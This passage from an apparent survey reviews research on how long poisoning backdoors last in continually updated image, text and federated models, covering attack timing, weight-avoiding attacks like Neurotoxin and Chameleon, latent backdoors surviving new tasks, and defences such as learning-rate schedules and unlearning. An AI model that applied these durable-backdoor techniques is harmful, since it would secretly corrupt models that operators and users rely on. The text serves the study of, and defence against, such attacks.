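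Apart from noise decay, a one-shot attacker can also choose the wrong attack size because it doesn't know the future data. In the kettle counter example, suppose the shop sells 10 kettles a day, its estimate is 10, and η = 0.05. A seller wants the estimate to be at least 12 when the shop reorders, ten clean updates after the attack. If honest sales stay at 10 a day, 67 fake sales are enough. But if they fall to 4 a day right after the attack, the estimate is only 9.6 at the reorder and the attack fails.

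A one-shot attacker who knew the future data would have added 148 fake sales. A seller who still had access on the last evening could have seen how low the estimate had fallen and added just 89. The fake sales fade at the same rate in every case, so the 67 fail only because the seller didn't foresee the drop in demand. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Margiotta and colleagues quantify this kind of loss, because they compare attackers only while the attack is running.

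### Choosing the moment to attack

An attacker who can make only a few alterations must also decide when to use them. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem on classifiers that don't learn from the stream. The attacker sees n inputs in sequence, each only once, and can alter at most k of them, without being able to undo a choice. These are evasion attacks, so noise decay doesn't affect them.

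The attacker faces a version of the secretary problem. An employer interviews n applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first one who is better than all of those. With a long list, this succeeds about 37% of the time (1/e). For the attacker, the applicants are inputs, and the best ones are those the classifier is most likely to get wrong after the attacker alters them.

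Mladenovic and colleagues measure an attacker's success by the competitive ratio, which is the expected value of the chosen inputs divided by the value of the best k inputs in hindsight. For k = 1, the best guarantee is 1/e, or about 0.37. For k = 2, 3 and 4, their selection rule guarantees at least 0.427, 0.457 and 0.477 on long streams. Even with these guarantees, an attacker could still lose more than half of the achievable value.

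The losses in the experiments were often much smaller. The table shows the share of chosen inputs that fooled the classifier after being altered with a simple method. The hardened classifier had been trained on altered images to make it more robust.

| Classifier | Number of attacks k | Random choice | Selection rule | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100 | 59.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
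| ImageNet, ordinary | 1,000 | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| MNIST, hardened | 10 | 2.1% | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| MNIST, hardened | 1,000 | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.9% |

Not knowing future inputs weakens the attack slightly when vulnerable inputs are common and more when they are rare. Part of the gap between the attacker's choices and those made in hindsight arises because the attacker judges each input with a substitute model, while the hindsight choices use the real classifier's errors.

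Both the guarantee and the experiments assume that the inputs arrive in random order. If the data change with the seasons instead, an attacker who learned in winter what a good opportunity looks like could find none all summer, or use up the whole budget in the first warm week. A poisoning attacker also has to consider noise decay. If the attacker only needs the model to be wrong on a certain date, waiting gives the poison less time to fade but leaves fewer opportunities to choose from.

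### Attacks that don't need to last

Noise decay matters much less to an attacker who wants immediate damage. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied an attack that makes many small changes over a long period. These changes keep the model's accuracy close to normal but make the model extremely sensitive to one later batch of training data, called the trigger batch. Training on that batch collapses the model's accuracy in a single update, before a monitoring system can stop the training. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, which acts when someone uses the model, the trigger batch does its damage during training.

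The paper's main example simulates federated learning on CIFAR-10. After 20,000 clean updates and 1,000 manipulated ones, the model's accuracy was 82.09%. One more update, on a trigger batch of unaltered data, reduced it to 27.66%. A single poisoned batch without preparation reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

In a simulation of ordinary online learning, where the attacker could only alter images slightly, accuracy never dropped by more than about 12 percentage points. Strictly limiting the size of each gradient also reduced the damage. In the federated simulation, the strictest limit on overall gradient length kept accuracy above 76%, although such limits also slow normal learning.

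*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later paper on detecting this attack, explains that spreading the effect over many model states avoids conspicuous changes to the data. This also means that the attack is sustained until the final step. The attacker keeps adjusting the data to the current model, so the preparation has no long clean period in which to fade. Pang and colleagues measure success by the drop from one update, so later recovery doesn't count against the attack.

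The attacker still needs to know the trigger batch in advance, because the method uses it throughout the preparation. If the batch consists of honest data, the attacker must know well ahead of time exactly which examples will arrive and when. An attacker who supplies the batch avoids this problem but needs access to the training data when the model is due to train on it.

### When the distribution changes

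Margiotta and colleagues leave changing distributions and correlations over time as open problems. Research from 2025 and 2026 examines conditions closer to these, mostly from the defender's side.

The certified bounds in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* limit the average damage, once the model has settled into a steady state, from an attacker who sees the model's entire history and supplies each item with a fixed probability. Defenders of online systems also seldom know the distribution of honest data in advance, so the paper tunes the learner on many simulated distributions, balancing accuracy on clean data against the worst possible damage. But within each simulation, the honest distribution stays the same.

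*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies a model that learns a series of tasks, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous parameters. The attacker knows the current model and the current task's data. Hu and Duan prove that if the attacker poisons a constant share of all tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the best solution, even if each shift is limited in size. The defender can't reliably distinguish the poison from a legitimate change between tasks, and a penalty strong enough to block the poison would also block legitimate changes.

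The model does converge if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long the series becomes, and the operator checks each update. This holds even if the individual attacks are arbitrarily strong. A sudden large change in the parameters could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that repairs earlier damage. To tell the two apart, Hu and Duan combine two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them, and they reject tasks that still look suspicious.

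Changing data therefore make it harder for a one-shot attacker to target an attack, but they help a sustained attacker hide. Hu and Duan's impossibility proof doesn't measure how much harder targeting becomes, because it gives all honest tasks the same distribution. The result extends to changing tasks because that setting includes the same-distribution case.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers an attacker with much less knowledge, who can alter the data for one task but has no access to the model or to any earlier or later task. Most standard defences assume an attacker controls only a small fraction of the training data. This may not hold for a model that learns one task at a time, because the attacker could control much of the data for the current task.

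## Image classifiers retrained on new data and new tasks

The linear results suggest that new data erase a backdoor only in the weights they constrain. Nobody can predict which weights those are in a deep network, so researchers plant a backdoor, keep training on clean data and measure how long it lasts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this for regularly updated image classifiers in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?*, the original version of *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*.

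### How many updates a backdoor survives

The main experiments use CIFAR10. Li and colleagues train the initial classifier, a ResNet-9 network, on half of the training images, and it reaches 92% accuracy. Before each update, they rotate the other half by a further 2 degrees, as if a camera were slowly tilting, and then fine-tune the current model on those images for five passes. The updates keep accuracy at 83% or higher, whereas without them it would fall to 47% after about 15 rotations.

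The attacker can alter training images and their labels but doesn't know the network, its training settings or how the data will change. In the default one-shot attack, the attacker adds the trigger, a yellow 4-by-4-pixel square, to 5% of the images in either the initial training data or the first update. Every backdoor starts with a success rate of at least 95%. The table shows lifespans averaged over five models, with a threshold of 50% and a maximum possible lifespan of 14.

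| Poisoned share of images | Trigger size (pixels) | Lifespan if planted in the initial data | Lifespan if planted in the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 × 4 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 4 × 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4 × 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 8 × 8 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 16 × 16 | 13.6 | 12.2 |

With the default trigger, a backdoor lasts between two and five updates. It lasts longer if the model learned it during initial training, and Li and colleagues suspect that full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. More poison makes a backdoor planted in the first update last longer, but it shortens the life of one planted during initial training. Li and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

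According to the paper's abstract, one-shot backdoors don't survive more than a few updates even with much larger triggers. But in the last row, the backdoor still worked after 12 to 14 updates with a 16 by 16 square as its trigger. A square that size covers a quarter of a CIFAR10 image, which makes it easy to spot.

The results also vary between datasets and networks. On MNIST, a default backdoor in the initial data lasted 13.8 of 14 updates. The updates may have had little to correct, since a digit classifier keeps 91% accuracy after 15 rotations of 2 degrees even without updates. But that wouldn't explain why backdoors planted in the first MNIST update lasted only 0.4 updates. On CIFAR10, the same kind of backdoor lasted 3.2 updates in a DenseNet-121 network and none in a ResNet-18.

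All these lifespans apply to models fine-tuned only on new data. When Li and colleagues instead retrained the model from scratch on the whole archive, including the poisoned images, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%.

### Larger shifts shorten the lifespan

To test the effect of distribution shift, Li and colleagues varied the size of the change between updates. These lifespans are for the default backdoor planted in the first update, with a threshold of 25%:

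| Type of change | No shift | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (2, 4 or 6 degrees) | 9.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Brightness | 10.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Hue | 9.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Saturation | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The backdoor fades even if the data don't change, but it generally fades faster when they do. Learning different images requires larger changes to the weights, which also disturb the backdoor. An attacker therefore can't predict how long a backdoor will last without knowing how the data will change. In the saturation experiment, the lifespan ranged from one update to nine.

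The changes are artificial, though, because each update reuses the same photographs, further rotated or recoloured. A real camera would also record new objects and scenes. Li and colleagues list the controlled drift and the use of only two datasets as limitations.

### A learning-rate schedule as a defence

As with the linear learner, a higher learning rate makes a one-shot attack fade faster. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the attack's lifespan at the 25% threshold from 5.4 updates to 1.0. Doubling the number of passes per update instead cut it to 3.6.

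A learning rate that stays high can prevent a model from settling on accurate weights, so Li and colleagues tested a schedule called slanted triangular learning rates. Within each update, the rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.5, 50 times the default, and then falls back to 0. The high rates in the middle move the weights far enough to disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates at the end let the model settle. High rates also strengthen weight decay, which shrinks even the weights that clean data don't constrain.

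With this schedule, the default backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after a single clean update, and normal accuracy was almost unchanged. Even the 16 by 16 trigger lasted only 1.0 update when planted in the first update. The defence has little downside for the operator and doesn't require anyone to detect the attack.

However, it does little against a sustained attacker. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning 5% of one update and then added a much smaller share of poison to every later one. Lifespans at the 50% threshold were:

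| Poisoned share of each later update | Constant learning rate | Slanted schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.01% | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.02% | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.05% | 14.0 | 14.0 |

A poisoning rate of 0.05% was enough to keep the backdoor working for the whole experiment under either schedule. If an update uses all 25,000 images in the second half of the dataset, that is about a dozen images. The defence therefore depends on how clean the operator can keep later data. A filter that caught 99% of an attacker's usual 5% would still let through 0.05%, which is enough.

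### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

The process that removes the backdoor can also erase knowledge the model is supposed to keep. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a network's performance on an earlier task when it trains on a new one. It happens because the tasks share weights, and training adjusts those weights for the new task without measuring performance on the old one. Li and colleagues tested each model only on images like those in its latest update, so their accuracy figures wouldn't show this kind of forgetting.

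Continual learning research aims to train a model on a series of tasks without it forgetting earlier ones. The two main methods are penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and repeating earlier examples during later training. Neither method distinguishes legitimate knowledge from a planted behaviour.

Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known penalty method. In the general form given by Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, it minimises

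loss on the new task + m · Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the previous task, Iᵢ is that weight's estimated importance for the task, and m is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the previous task's data contained a backdoor. Training stores the backdoor in some of the weights, so their final values θᵢ* are already poisoned. The algorithm then estimates importance. If it uses the poisoned data, the weights behind the backdoor look important because changing them would increase the loss on the poisoned examples. Even if it uses only clean data, it protects any of those weights that the legitimate task also needs. During the next task, the penalty pulls the protected weights back towards their poisoned values.

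A single weight shows how much this can matter. Say the backdoor has shifted it by δ, and the new task has curvature λ and would return it to its original value. Without a penalty, enough training removes the whole shift. With one, training settles where the two forces balance, and the share of the shift that remains is

2mI / (λ + 2mI)

If 2mI equals λ, half of the shift survives the task. If 2mI is nine times λ, 90% survives each task, so 66% is left after four tasks at the same ratio. More clean data from the same task wouldn't reduce the surviving share further, because the balance point doesn't depend on how long training lasts.

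Replay can preserve a backdoor more directly. Suppose 5% of a task's examples are poisoned and the operator stores 200 of them at random for later use. The store will contain ten poisoned examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 28,500. The model then trains on the poisoned examples again in every later task, with the attacker's labels, so a one-time attack becomes a sustained one without further action by the attacker. If stored examples make up a tenth of the training data, 0.5% of the data is poisoned, which is ten times the share that preserved the backdoor in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

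Some methods replay artificial examples from a generative model instead. For this replay to preserve a backdoor, the generator has to reproduce the trigger, which it may fail to do if the trigger is small or rare. The previous version of the classifier then labels the generated images, and if it is poisoned, it will give the attacker's label to those that contain the trigger.

### Backdoors designed to outlast new tasks

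Ordinary backdoors fade under these remedies, although the arguments above show how the remedies could preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* tested three existing attacks, including BadNets, on a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR10 as five tasks of two classes each, with the backdoors in the first task. When the model was trained with a method called Learning without Forgetting, all three attacks failed on an example picture of a dog after two or three more tasks. Heat maps showed the model's attention moving from the trigger to the dog's face.

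Learning without Forgetting trains the updated model to match the old model's predictions while it learns the new task. It doesn't protect the backdoor, possibly because new images without the trigger never produce the old model's response to it. The backdoors faded but didn't disappear. Their success rates still averaged 73% to 75% over all five tasks, although these averages include the early tasks, when the backdoors worked best.

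The paper then introduces two attacks designed to last by making the backdoor depend on parts of the network that later tasks barely change. Such parts exist because different tasks rely mostly on different neurons. In one experiment, no two tasks shared more than 6.4% of the neurons they used. The weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average during later training, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. In the linear model, these parts correspond to directions along which the loss on new data is almost flat.

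Both attacks need more access than the ability to submit poisoned images:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind task backdoor | The code that computes the training loss, which the operator uses for every task | Access to the training data and settings |
| Latent task backdoor | The whole training process for one task | Any influence on the other tasks |

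The blind attack is a sustained attack, because the altered code runs again whenever the model learns a task. Its success in later tasks therefore isn't evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training. The latent attack does test this, because it is one-shot and the later training is clean. It could happen when a company downloads a pretrained model from a public platform and trains it further with its own clean code and data.

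The main experiments combined two network types, six continual learning algorithms and three series of tasks. Four of the algorithms used penalties or similar constraints, and two used replay. One series of tasks came from CIFAR10 and two came from MNIST. The latent attack's success rates ranged from 82% to 95% across the 36 combinations. The average loss of normal accuracy for each network and type of algorithm was at most about 5 percentage points. In a control experiment, a backdoor placed in randomly chosen neurons failed from the second task on.

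The attack's success was similar with both types of algorithm, even though replay let the weights change much more. In a small network, the average change was 9.52 with one replay method and 3.93 with elastic weight consolidation. But the attacker adapted the attack to each type of algorithm, so the similar results don't show that both types preserve an ordinary backdoor equally well.

The latent backdoor fades very slowly. On a series of ten MNIST tasks with elastic weight consolidation, its success rate stayed between 81% and 97% and fell by less than 1.4 percentage points per task on average. At that rate, a backdoor that started at 97% would take more than 30 tasks to reach 50%. Results were similar for a text classifier that learned ten tasks, where the success rate averaged 93.4% and reached a low of 85% in the last task.

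The attack also worked against two defences. SentiNet looks for small image regions that determine the model's answer. I-BAU searches for slight input changes that could activate a backdoor, then trains the model to resist them. The attack's success rate was 90% without a defence, 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. I-BAU also reduced normal accuracy from 83% to 79%, a larger drop than in the attack's success rate.

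These figures come from one network, one dataset and one learning algorithm. The attacker also knew each defence in advance and had modified the backdoor to evade it. In practice, whoever plants a backdoor in a downloaded model may not know which defence its future owner will use. The slanted learning-rate schedule wasn't one of the two defences tested, so it is unclear whether larger weight changes would remove a backdoor of this kind.

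### Attacks that aim to cause forgetting

Umer and Polikar study an attacker who tries to make a model lose what it learned from an old task by tampering with the training data for later ones. The attacker can't see the model's parameters. In their experiments, a classifier learns five tasks made from MNIST digits. The first task's training data are clean, and 1% of the data for each of the other four contain a trigger too faint for people to see.

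When the tasks were to classify digits rotated by different angles, accuracy on the first task dropped from 88% to 10% with elastic weight consolidation and from 96% to 12% with generative replay. Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed, so an operator who checked only recent tasks on clean images would have missed the drop. Replay did not protect the first task from this attacker, who knew about it and took the replayed images into account. Umer and Polikar consider replay a natural defence against attackers who don't know about it.

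Forgetting would be a different kind of lasting harm because noise decay doesn't repair it. Clean updates can wear away what a backdoor adds to a model, but lost knowledge returns only if the model trains on the old task again, and updates on other tasks may make the loss worse. An operator who has discarded the old data can't undo the damage even after discovering the attack. The attacker also needs to know less about future training, since the knowledge under attack is already in the model.

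But the experiments don't quite demonstrate this harm. At test time, every image from the first task carried the trigger except images of zero, the attacker's chosen answer. The remaining 10% accuracy is roughly the share of zeros. The model may still have recognised ordinary images from that task well, in which case the attack was a backdoor that the attacker used only on old inputs. The attack also continued through the last task, so the results don't show how long its effect would have lasted afterwards.

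### Is a forgotten backdoor gone?

A backdoor whose success rate has dropped to zero may be gone or only inactive. One way to check is to train the model on a small amount of new poisoned data and do the same with a model that never had the backdoor. If the first model learns the behaviour much faster, some of the original backdoor remained.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced such a test for models that a defender has cleaned: a short round of further training on data that include a few poisoned examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the test to models cleaned with three leading methods. All three methods had reduced the attack's success rate to low levels, but the retraining brought it back above 80% in most cases. Models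 that had never been poisoned largely resisted the same retraining. So in most of the cleaned models, the backdoor had been suppressed but not removed.

Both papers also describe an attacker who can revive a backdoor without access to training. Such an attacker can only send inputs to the cleaned model and observe its answers, but uses those answers to find altered inputs that activate what is left of the backdoor.

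Zhu and colleagues explain the residue by treating the backdoor as one task in a continual learning series and its removal as a later task. They use a linear approximation of the network, in which forgetting is

‖G · (θ_after − θ_before)‖²

Here G contains the gradients of the model's outputs on the old task's inputs, and the bracket is the change in the weights. Training erases old behaviour only if it moves the weights in directions that affect those outputs. A change perpendicular to those directions, however large, causes no forgetting.

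This formula also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues cite findings that similar tasks cause more forgetting, while Li and colleagues found that larger distribution shifts do. Similarity here means that two tasks use the same directions in weight space, so more of any change affects the old behaviour. A larger distribution shift increases the size of the change. A backdoor therefore fades fastest when later training makes large changes to the weights it depends on.

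Zhu and colleagues consider a backdoor completely removed if the cleaned model gives the same outputs as a model that never had it, on both clean and triggered inputs. To approach this, a defender should push the weights directly against the change the backdoor made, without moving them in directions the legitimate task needs. Ordinary clean updates contain no triggered images, so nothing in them specifically pushes the weights this way. In some attacks, the backdoor's directions also overlap with those the task needs, so removing the backdoor lowers accuracy.

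Equal outputs are a stricter standard than a low attack success rate, but they may still not be enough to show that a backdoor is gone. Two models with the same outputs on all relevant inputs would respond identically to further training in the linear approximation, but a real network's internal features change during training, so one of the two could still relearn the backdoor faster.

The defender doesn't usually know the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues generate substitutes for triggered images. They alter images so that the poisoned model assigns them to the attacker's class, while keeping the original content, and then train the model to label them correctly. The method needs only a small set of clean data. In their own tests, attack success rates stayed low even after attempts to revive the backdoor.

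All this evidence comes from models that went through a deliberate, usually brief, cleaning step. Li and colleagues' classifiers lost their backdoors through repeated updates on changing data, which may erase more. Their sustained attacks don't show how much was erased, because a dozen poisoned images per update might have either maintained an existing backdoor or been enough to create it again from scratch. Giving the same dozen images to a classifier that had never been poisoned would distinguish between the two explanations.

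## Federated learning: backdoors after the attacker has left

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, such as phones. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns only its changes to the model, which the server averages into a new shared model. An attacker who controls a few devices can submit any changes, but only in rounds when the server selects one of those devices. Once the attacker loses the devices, all updates come from normal training, and the backdoor the attacker planted starts to fade.

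### One poisoned round

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested what an attacker can do in a single round. Averaging normally leaves one device with little influence. In their image experiments, each update counted for only a hundredth of its size, so the attacker magnified its update until it outweighed the others. Poisoning the training data without magnifying the update failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

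Each test covered 5 rounds before the attack and 95 after it. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Some backdoors lasted longer than others. In the image tests, where the attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars are more like the images on honest devices, whose updates then overwrite the backdoor.

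A model that predicts the next word showed a similar pattern. The attacker wanted it to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Backdoors faded sooner if the phrase was common or the final word was rare. Even one of the weaker backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The suggested explanation is again that common phrases also occur in honest users' text. This is plausible because 94% of the model's weights represent individual words, and each device updates only those for words in its own data. The weights for a rare word can therefore go unchanged for many rounds, just as new data leave some directions unchanged in a linear learner.

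The timing of the attack also mattered. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. Early in training, the devices all learn the same common patterns, so their combined update is large. Later, their updates mostly reflect differences between users' data and cancel out. Backdoors therefore fade more slowly in a mature model, which is the kind most people use.

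### Why backdoors vanish

In a single-weight example, *Neurotoxin* (Zhang et al.) attributes the backdoor's decline to honest updates that overwrite the attacker's change. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of overwriting the change, independently of earlier rounds. The change would then have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of surviving 40 rounds. If the chance of overwriting were 0.5% per round, the chance of survival would be about 82%.

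A real backdoor depends on many weights, so it can fail more abruptly. Suppose it uses 100 weights, each with the same 5% risk of being overwritten per round, and works as long as at least half are intact. It has about a 98% chance of still working after 10 rounds but less than a 1% chance after 20. This is a simplification, since honest updates usually move weights gradually, and often many at once.

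Durable attacks generally store the backdoor in weights that honest updates rarely change. Such weights exist because most of the size of an honest update comes from a small share of the weights. The Neurotoxin attack uses the previous round's combined update to estimate which weights honest updates change most, then avoids changing them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with a server that limited the size of each update. After 40 rounds of attack, the plain backdoors had lifespans of 11, 17 and 18 rounds for three groups of trigger phrases, at a threshold of 50%. Neurotoxin extended these to 67, 70 and 54 rounds. After 100 rounds of attack, the gain was smaller for the third group, whose phrases were less common. Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan there from 159 rounds to 173.

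An attacker who avoids too many weights makes the backdoor harder to learn, so it fades sooner. In one test, the strictest version reduced the backdoor's lifespan from 44 rounds to 6.

A backdoor can also last because it tolerates changes to the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the attacker's loss, which shows how quickly the backdoor deteriorates as the weights change. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 899 for the plain backdoor and 210 for Neurotoxin. The same change in weights should therefore damage the Neurotoxin backdoor less, in addition to any benefit from avoiding the weights that honest devices change.

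### Simulating the other users

Neurotoxin relies on a prediction that honest devices will keep changing roughly the same weights. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker instead simulates the coming rounds to make up for not knowing what will happen in them.

The method starts from what a clairvoyant attacker would do, which is to choose the update that minimises the sum, over the next k rounds, of

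backdoor loss + ordinary loss

The ordinary loss keeps the model doing its normal job. A real attacker can't see other users' data, so it simulates those users with samples of its own clean data. This resembles the way online attackers replan against sampled futures, except that this attacker may have to wait many rounds before it can correct a mistake.

In the main tests, the server selected the attacker in 50 or 100 random rounds out of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. The server limited the size of updates. The table shows the average attack success rate after the last attack, over five runs:

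| Task | Plain attack | Attack that simulates other users |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, data spread unevenly over devices | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, data spread evenly | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next word, Reddit | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26.9% | 29.9% |

When the attacker could instead act in every round of a limited window, the gain on uneven CIFAR-10 data was only about 4 percentage points, compared with 26 here. Foresight probably helps an attacker more when they have few chances to repair the backdoor.

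Simulating more future rounds planted the backdoor faster but didn't always make it last longer. Wen and colleagues tried simulating 3 to 11 rounds on CIFAR-10, and 9 rounds gave the highest success rate at the end of training. One possible reason is that errors in the simulated updates build up from round to round.

The attacker's guess can fail if its own data does not resemble other people's, and Wen and colleagues consider the amount of data the attacker holds critical. The guess can also fail if the server combines updates differently from how the attacker assumes. This attack is designed for a server that averages updates and limits their size. A server can stop the attack by taking the median of the updates, or by using Krum, a rule that selects the one update closest to the others.

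In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) later ran the same attack with increasingly uneven data. Its lifespan fell from 229 rounds to 193 and then to 137, as one would expect if the attacker's data became a worse guide to everyone else's. In the same tests, Neurotoxin's lifespan rose from 112 rounds to 230 and then fell to 214. But these results come from one backdoor on one dataset, so they are only weak evidence for that explanation.

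Neurotoxin uses the previous round's update to estimate which weights are important, but an attacker who takes part only occasionally may not have seen that update. Wen and colleagues therefore estimated the important weights from the attacker's own data. The resulting backdoor lasted longer than the plain attack's but took a long time to plant, and overall this version did worse than simulating other users.

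### Which honest data erase a backdoor

Dai and Li also ran an experiment that bears on the hypothesis about common triggers. They planted the striped-wall backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest devices. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed cars and faded faster when they removed birds, the attacker's target class. Removing other kinds of image made little difference.

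Honest participants' images of ordinary cars look like the poisoned images but have a different label, so training on them weakens the backdoor and can erase it, even if none of them contain the trigger. Their images of birds have the label the attacker wants, so training on those can reinforce the backdoor. To predict how long a backdoor will last, an attacker would need to know how common both kinds of image will be on the devices that take part later.

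The Chameleon attack uses this by making the model's internal representation of the poisoned images less like that of cars and more like that of birds. Dai and Li compared it with the plain attack, Neurotoxin and the attack from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* in the same system. With the striped-wall backdoor, Chameleon's lifespan was 1,106 rounds, and the best of the others reached 283. With the racing-stripe backdoor, Chameleon's lifespan was 264 rounds, and the best of the others reached 70. Dai and Li attribute the shorter lifespans to the racing stripes varying more in colour and position than the walls.

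### Which lifespans are comparable

In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead measure persistence by the attack success rate 120 rounds after their attack, FCBA, has finished. They compare that rate only with the rate for DBA, an earlier attack that splits a trigger into parts and gives each part to a different device. FCBA also uses combinations of those parts.

| Study | Data and backdoor | Measure | New attack | Comparison |
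|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled as another | Lifespan, 50% threshold | 1,723 rounds | 943 (plain attack) |
| Dai and Li | CIFAR-100, bicycles on a black background | Lifespan, 50% threshold | 661 rounds | 133 (plain attack), 229 (best earlier attack) |
| Liu and colleagues | MNIST, small white blocks | Success after 120 rounds | 99.5% | 64.6% (DBA) |
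| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small white blocks | Success after 120 rounds | 79.5% | 70.7% (DBA) |
| Liu and colleagues | Road signs, small white blocks | Success after 120 rounds | 57.8% | 1.0% (DBA) |

Dai and Li provide the most direct comparison because they test all the attacks with the same data, devices and server. Their results also show that Chameleon's advantage depends on the setting. In the original bicycle test, it lasted nearly three times as long as the best earlier attack, but with more uneven data it lasted only 13% longer than Neurotoxin (261 rounds against 230). Neurotoxin lasted 112 rounds in the original test, compared with 133 for the plain attack, although Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin as always more durable.

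The comparison between FCBA and DBA is less even. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels, but FCBA used 14 malicious devices over 14 rounds and DBA used 4 over 4. DBA lasted longer when they spread it over 14 rounds with the same 4 devices, so part of FCBA's advantage comes from a longer attack. The choice of measure also affects the comparison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both attacks were still above 50% after 120 rounds, so lifespans at that threshold would show no difference between them within this period.

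How long the plain attack lasts varies widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues' lasted 943 rounds and Dai and Li's lasted 133, although both used CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 network and a 50% threshold. This sevenfold gap is larger than any gain Dai and Li report for Chameleon. The backdoors differed, as did the number of devices (1,000 and 100) and the length of the attack (200 and 150 rounds). *Neurotoxin* also gives two lifespans for its own attack on CIFAR-10, 279 and 405 rounds, against the same baseline of 116.

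The definition of lifespan is also somewhat ambiguous. A backdoor's lifespan can be counted until its success rate first drops below the threshold, or until the last round above it. The second count is longer for backdoors like those in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image tests, where the success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. *Neurotoxin* defines lifespan the first way in words but the second way in its formula. Dai and Li use the second.

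Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2022) report in *PerDoor* an average 10.5-fold gain in persistence over traditional backdoors on CIFAR-10. Their attacker watches the model for 20 or 30 rounds before acting, then targets weights that change little and matter little to the main task. The attacker also tailors the trigger to each image, while the traditional backdoors use a fixed one, so the gain can't all be credited to the choice of weights.

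### Attacks since 2023

Some later attacks adapt the trigger as well as the model. *A3FL* (2023) optimises its trigger to withstand the model's later training and reports that its backdoor outlasted those of all the attacks it was compared with. *SPA* (2025) makes the model's internal representations of poisoned inputs resemble those of the target class, much as Chameleon does. After an attack window of 100 rounds, SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, until training stopped, so the backdoor's full lifespan is unknown. A3FL lasted about as long in the same test, in which the server had no defences.

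*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested its attack against FLAME, a defence that filters out suspicious updates. Malicious devices took part for the first 400 rounds, then only honest ones did. The new backdoor's success rate stayed high, while those of BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined. In *DOPA* (2025), an attack from a single device kept its success rate close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds under some defences and remained effective for up to 1,200 under a stronger one. These figures count rounds of training, so they don't measure how long the backdoor lasted after the attacker's last update.

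Some recent backdoors fall well below full strength. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, found that the backdoor's success rate fell quickly to about 40%, then declined much more slowly. In the most persistent case, it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack.

This pattern could arise if the attacker's changes fade faster in one group of weights than in another. Suppose 60% of a backdoor's effect comes from weights that lose 10% of their remaining change each round, and 40% comes from weights that lose 0.05%. About 42% of the effect would be left after 30 rounds, and 25% after 919. An operator who saw only the first 30 rounds would expect the backdoor to disappear far sooner than it does.

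### Defences that rely on decay

The simplest defence is to keep training on devices the operator trusts. Zhang and colleagues note that this removes ordinary backdoors quickly, but that durable ones take more time and resources to remove.

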